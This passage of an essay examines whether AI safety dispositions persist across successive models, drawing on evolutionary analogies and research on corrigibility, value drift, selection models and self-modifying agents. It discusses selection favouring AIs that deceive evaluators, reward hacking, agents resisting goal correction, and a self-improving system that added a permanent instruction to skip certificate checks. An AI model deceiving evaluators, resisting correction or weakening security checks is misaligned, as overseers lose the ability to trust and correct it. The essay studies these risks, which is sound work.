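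Tice and colleagues found a hint that a model's initial behaviour may not show how readily it learns. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made the most bad choices at first, but after the same fine-tuning as the others, it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. Each kind of model was trained only once, so the result could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to use a model's behaviour before fine-tuning to judge how readily it will learn.

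The evidence on students is also indirect. In Anthropic's experiments, training on answers written by Claude made another copy of Claude behave better. But Claude wrote those answers under special instructions and with the constitution provided, so the experiments do not show that a disposition trained into a model passes to its successor without such help. The hereditary traits that Google DeepMind found in Gemini suggest that some dispositions pass to students even when no one intends it.

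A teacher's traits don't always pass to its students, however. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained models on answers about finance from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is heavily censored on subjects sensitive to China. The students got better at finance but no more censored. Conmy's Qwen teacher, by contrast, passed on its denials of facts about China through answers to a broad mixture of prompts. The teachers and students differed too, but one plausible explanation is that a trait transfers only when the training data includes material related to it. If so, a successor that learns only coding from an honest model might not inherit much honesty.

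A test over several generations would be more useful still. Gong and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety protections survive long sequences of different updates, and none of these experiments followed a safety disposition through three successive models. Small losses would compound. If each model kept 99% of its predecessor's tendency to refuse, about 90% would remain after ten generations, but if each kept 95%, only about 60% would remain. A one-generation experiment with a few percentage points of error could easily fail to distinguish these two rates.

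### When the lasting disposition is a mistake

Whatever makes a good disposition last can also preserve a bad one. Baines and colleagues' midtraining instilled profit-seeking as effectively as respect for the charter. A specification that suits today's models may also contain unnoticed errors. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that behaviour chosen for current models will shape much more powerful ones, even though developers regard their specifications as provisional. OpenAI, for example, writes its specification for at most three months ahead.

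Forethought, a research organisation, describes several sources of this inertia. Models pick up habits from their predecessors' outputs and from what people write about them online. A company will also hesitate to rewrite a specification that its engineers, lawyers and leadership have agreed on and that it has tried out in billions of conversations. Users dislike changes, which made it hard for OpenAI to drop GPT-4o. Other companies build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Public expectations can also be useful, because if everyone knows that models are politically impartial, a government can't demand a partisan one without people noticing.

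Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change, since a developer can train against them, but abstract attitudes may be much harder to change. The danger would be greatest if models were improving each other within weeks, because the people in charge would face many urgent decisions and might keep the old specification simply because it seemed safe. Forethought therefore recommends preparing alternatives in advance, including draft specifications, training data and trial models.

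The natural reply is to make corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, the disposition that lasts, so that other mistakes can still be fixed. OpenAI's experiment offers some support, since corrigibility was one of the 15 traits and the trained model resisted harmful personas without becoming generally stubborn. When the researchers told both models to play a careful medical adviser, their scores rose by about the same amount. But the researchers had already sorted the instructions into helpful and harmful, so the experiment didn't test the difficult case, a correction that the developers think is right and the model judges harmful. OpenAI's recent models are also relatively weak on corrigibility, according to Jagadeesh and colleagues.

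A model's willingness to change is different from how easily training changes it. Training adjusts the weights whether or not the model approves, and the charter copies lost their habit while still endorsing the charter in conversation. A model could also be willing to change yet keep reverting to its pretrained behavior. Willingness matters most when a model has some control over the training, for instance when it writes training examples for its successor. Tice and colleagues' question about designing a successor tests this willingness, and in the good answer the model accepts that its own preferences may not survive.

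Forethought doubts that complete corrigibility is good in every future. A model that accepts any correction could help a small group take power, and Forethought finds it plausible that the best future needs AIs that act more independently. Anthropic's constitution also allows for making Claude less corrigible later. But a corrigible model would let its developers make it more independent, while an independent model might not let them reverse the change. That is a good reason to start with corrigibility, provided the people making the corrections can be trusted.

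## What changes when successors are designed rather than produced by mutation?

A developer who wants a safety disposition to last could look at what has kept the ground squirrels' response to snakes in place, then try to do the same for a model. That would rely on an argument by analogy:

1. AI models form lineages. Models differ, successors resemble their predecessors, and developers continue some lines and abandon others.
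2. The factors that preserve a disposition in animals have counterparts in AI. They include a danger that remains, a low cost when the danger is absent, a shared basis with something else the animal needs, and faithful copying.
3. These counterparts affect AI dispositions in much the same way as the originals affect animal ones.
4. A developer who supplies them can therefore expect a safety disposition to last.

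The first premise, that AI can meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, is true but doesn't imply much, because products in a market can meet them too. Boudry and Friederich accept the premise in *The Selfish Machine?*, but they prefer to ask how closely a process resembles the standard biological cases, in which changes are mostly small and pass only from parents to offspring. AI development is less like these cases, because developers borrow ideas from rival lines, replace whole designs at once and plan ahead.

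The second premise mostly holds. A safety test that every new model must pass is like a predator that never leaves, and honesty about medicine may share weights with honesty about code. The third premise is the weakest. The squirrels' defence has lasted partly because mutation is slow and undirected, whereas Baines and colleagues reversed most of a model's trained habit with 164 examples.

### Five differences from biological inheritance

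| Difference | Effect on persistence | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directed design instead of random mutation | Easier or harder, depending on the designer | A designer can restore a lost disposition at once, or remove it at once |
| Exact copying of weights | Easier, while the design stays the same | Copying loses nothing, though it also preserves every flaw |
| Few generations | Slightly easier | Small losses have less time to add up |
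| Large changes in each generation | Harder | One new training method can undo what mutation would take thousands of generations to erode |
| Developers can inspect, restore or reject a successor | Easier, for faults that someone notices | A population can't go back to an earlier generation, but a developer can |

Exact copying is a smaller advantage than it seems, because cells also copy very accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most about one in ten billion DNA letters per copy, so copying three billion letters introduces less than one error on average. Most change in AI comes from what developers do to the weights after copying them.

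Mild selection could hardly have changed the quolls in 13 generations, but a small number of AI generations is less reassuring because training a single model involves many updates, each of which can select for or against a disposition. In the earlier bug-fixing example, five updates were enough to make honest admissions of failure rare.

The biggest advantage over biology is that developers can inspect and restore models. Nobody can now measure how wary Astell Island's first quolls were, but a developer can store every model and test it years later. That helps only if the developer knows what to test for. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Some test tasks used self-signed certificates, which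 a program can't verify in the normal way, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

Clean tests alone evidently did not remove the fault. Someone would have had to find and delete the instruction, or go back to a version without it. Pu and colleagues add that later versions may be harder to correct if a system can also change its own auditing or rollback procedures.

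### Harris's tree of designs

The usual mathematics of evolution assumes small mutations that later mutations can reverse. Harris instead uses a tree in which each point is a program and its branches lead to the programs it might design. A lineage practically never returns to an earlier program, because there are so many possibilities. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

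In this model, people don't control what a program designs, but they do decide how much computing power to give its descendants. That amount is the program's fitness, *f*. If *y*ₘ is the amount of program *m* in one generation and *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that *m* designs program *n*, the amount of *n* in the next generation is

*y*′ₙ = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ

Average fitness can fall in this model. In the simplest case, each program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. Selection can't prevent the decline because there are no alternatives to select from.

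Fitness can fall even when there is a choice. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but designs only programs with a fitness of 1, which then design others like themselves. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting with one unit of each:

| Generation | A's line | B's line | Average fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
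| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 2.0 |

A is the better program, but B's line takes over because B is better at designing successors. Average fitness never returns to 2.5.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent, which is the factor by which a program's whole line grows per generation in the long run. If *f̄*₀, *f̄*₁ and so on are the line's average fitness in successive generations, the exponent is the value that

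(*f̄*₀ × *f̄*₁ × … × *f̄*ₛ₋₁)^(1/*s*)

approaches as the number of generations, *s*, increases. (In some cases it never settles, and Harris uses upper and lower limits instead.) The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. Suppose a tenth of each program's descendants in the example are locked copies. A's locked copies keep its fitness of 3, so they triple every generation. By generation 10, they make up 85% of the population, and average fitness is about 2.85 and approaching 3.

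A weaker condition is that every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. That prevents a permanent collapse, but average fitness may still go up and down forever, because a good successor can have bad descendants.

A developer could approximate locking by storing old models and going back to them whenever they outperform the new ones. But locking preserves whatever people reward. Suppose a safe model has a fitness of 1.9, an unsafe one has a fitness of 2, and both only make exact copies of themselves. The safe model's share would fall from 50% to about 37% after 10 generations and 7% after 50. Harris also points out that a high average isn't enough if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

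### Why selection can favour deception

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. The two traits can occur in any combination and evolve independently. Under the same conditions as before, both approach their highest reachable values.

Suppose an honest program has a fitness of 2 and an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 2.5, because people overestimate its work. If the two start out equally common and only copy themselves, fewer than 10% of the programs will be honest after ten generations. The evaluators don't want deception, but they make it more common by giving more computing power to the programs that seem better.

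The result assumes that deception always increases a program's fitness. If deceiving people took effort away from a program's tasks, or if evaluators cut off every program they caught lying, the fittest program might be honest. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of code from different lineages, and designers that adjust their strategy to how people behave. The last omission could make the model too optimistic, because an AI that understood its evaluators might design a deceptive successor in one step.

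Harris tentatively proposes replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as how well a program performs a well-defined computing task. Programs would then gain no extra computing power by appearing useful to people. Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in these criteria, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking.

This should work best in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Even there, rewarding answers that match a correct key can reinforce a bad habit, as it did when Soubki and colleagues' models learned to copy hints. Using another model as the judge may not help, because a model trained on human ratings could be fooled by the same things that fooled the raters.

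The remedy has a more serious problem with safety, because nobody has an answer key for whether a model is honest about its intentions. If developers allocated computing power purely by task performance, nothing would select for that honesty, and even a small disadvantage could gradually eliminate it. Similarly, nothing selected for the quolls' wariness once the predators were gone. Objective criteria could therefore reduce selection for deceiving people but also end selection for some of the traits people most want to keep.

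### Would an AI preserve its values on purpose?

In Harris's model, no program has preferences about what its descendants value, but a capable AI might. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this holds. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that allows it to replace its goal of winning with one that is always completely satisfied. Suppose that it would win 60% of its future games with its present goal but only 5% after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future:

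| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 60% | 100% | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without realising that it would play differently | 60% | 60% | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how it would play | 60% | 5% | Keeps the goal |

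Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, any changes it makes to itself will be harmless by the standard of its original goal. The same reasoning should apply when it designs a successor. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of tampering. For example, an agent playing chess could alter the chess program so that losing positions count as wins.

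This kind of persistence is a drawback when the goal is badly specified, because a realistic agent will resist correction. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent designed to learn its values gradually may want to stop learning, because it would judge any later values by its present ones and find them worse.

An agent also needs some way to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. A weak chess player can't foresee a champion's moves, but can still expect the champion to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict form of this problem in 2013, for agents that act only after proving that an action is safe. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* is a less technical guide to their paper. ("Tiling" means that a property repeats from one agent to the next, like a pattern of tiles.)

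Suppose the successor also acts only on proof. Its designer can't check every future action, so it would like to conclude that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same system of reasoning, because a consistent system can't prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true. The designer could trust a successor with a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

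Agents that use probabilities may avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do keep their properties over time. But all these results concern idealised agents. A language model has many tendencies that may conflict, and nobody can read a single goal from its weights, so it isn't clear what it would try to preserve.

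### How values can drift anyway

An AI's values can also change without any model deciding to change them. In a research agenda written with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Pope argues that models probably pose more risk when they improve their successors' training data than when they improve the algorithms. Models get most of their behaviour from data, and new algorithms have rarely made one set of values more likely than another.

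One of the agenda's examples is a model that deletes whatever seems "factually implausible" from its successor's training text. If the model is slightly prejudiced against some group, it will delete more of the favourable texts about that group, and its successor will be more prejudiced. If each round removed 10% of the favourable texts and none of the hostile ones, an even split would become 26% favourable after ten rounds, or sooner if the prejudice grew.

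Pope and colleagues worry that the meanings of a model's words may also change after several rounds of training on text that models have selected. This would undermine deliberate preservation, because a model can protect only its current values and must judge a successor by its current standards. If its idea of honesty had shifted, it would not detect a problem in a successor that shared that idea.

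Keeping some of the old data may slow the drift. The agenda cites researchers at Meta who preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks by making old examples 1% of its new training data. That experiment tested abilities, so preserving values might require a larger share. The choice of examples also matters, because a model that repeatedly selects which ones to keep can amplify its own bias.

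Competition could make drift worse. Checking a successor's values takes time, so a developer or model that skips the checks can produce successors faster. In Harris's terms, carelessness would then increase fitness, at least until it caused a failure that people noticed.

For now, drift seems more likely than deliberate preservation. Researchers have measured drift in training loops where no model was trying to change anything. Even experienced developers have trouble predicting the effects of a change in training data. A model that could predict these effects much better might be able to preserve its values, including any mistaken ones.

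### Are AIs more like wolves or dogs?

People who disagree about what evolution implies for AI disagree partly about which animals make the better comparison. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. Companies and armies under competitive pressure would therefore end up with AIs that replace people, deceive them and gain power. To counter this, Hendrycks suggests designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

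Boudry and Friederich reply that this confuses two kinds of selection, which differ in who controls reproduction. Lewontin's conditions cover both wolves, which nobody breeds, and dogs, which people have often bred to be gentle and obedient. People decide which AI models to develop and release, so AIs are domesticated in this sense, and selection needn't make them selfish. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, though. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for being good at killing.

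Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's warning would apply if people lost control and AIs had "gone feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without supervision. But they doubt that this evolution would have to be blind, because intelligent AIs might plan it themselves.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. They answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish in each generation without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

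This answer works better for selfishness than for deception. In Harris's model, deception builds up gradually because it improves a program's evaluations, and no program has to be selfish at the start. Breeders also get traits they didn't select for, as Belyaev did when the foxes he bred for tameness developed floppy ears. People now leave much of the selection within training to other models, so they don't choose all of a model's traits even if they decide which models to release.

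More recently, in *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They take ecosystem scenarios more seriously than Boudry does. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control of AI reproduction to remain "absolute and complete".

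Boudry also acknowledges the danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds it a stronger reason for concern than instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. In *What Does AI Want?*, he reports that the journal that published the warning about evolvable AI has since printed his commentary on it, with a short reply. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely people are to lose control of AI reproduction, and we can't settle that by comparing dogs with wolves.

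### What human evolution can and can't show

Researchers also dispute what the evolution of human intelligence implies for AI. Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to improve much faster. They point out that evolution took a very long time to produce humans, whose learning then transformed the world in a few thousand years. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI that improves far faster than training does.

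*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the rapid growth of human capabilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but its genes pass on almost none of it, so most of that knowledge is lost when the animal dies. Humans began to pass on much more of what they learned through culture, so knowledge accumulated. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so they have no similar barrier to overcome.

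*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode doesn't make evolution useless as evidence for everything else. The same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since they usually differ from new ones in some known way. This is a fair objection to ignoring evolution altogether, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a sharp left turn. Pope's contrast between humans and other animals is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Young finches learn songs from older ones, and monkeys learn fear from each other, so the difference must lie in how much people pass on and how well it accumulates.

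Pope's argument is about abilities, but his point about transmission also matters for dispositions. An AI successor can inherit what its predecessor learned, including its mistakes, so the chains of finches and human learners model succession through text better than the squirrels do.
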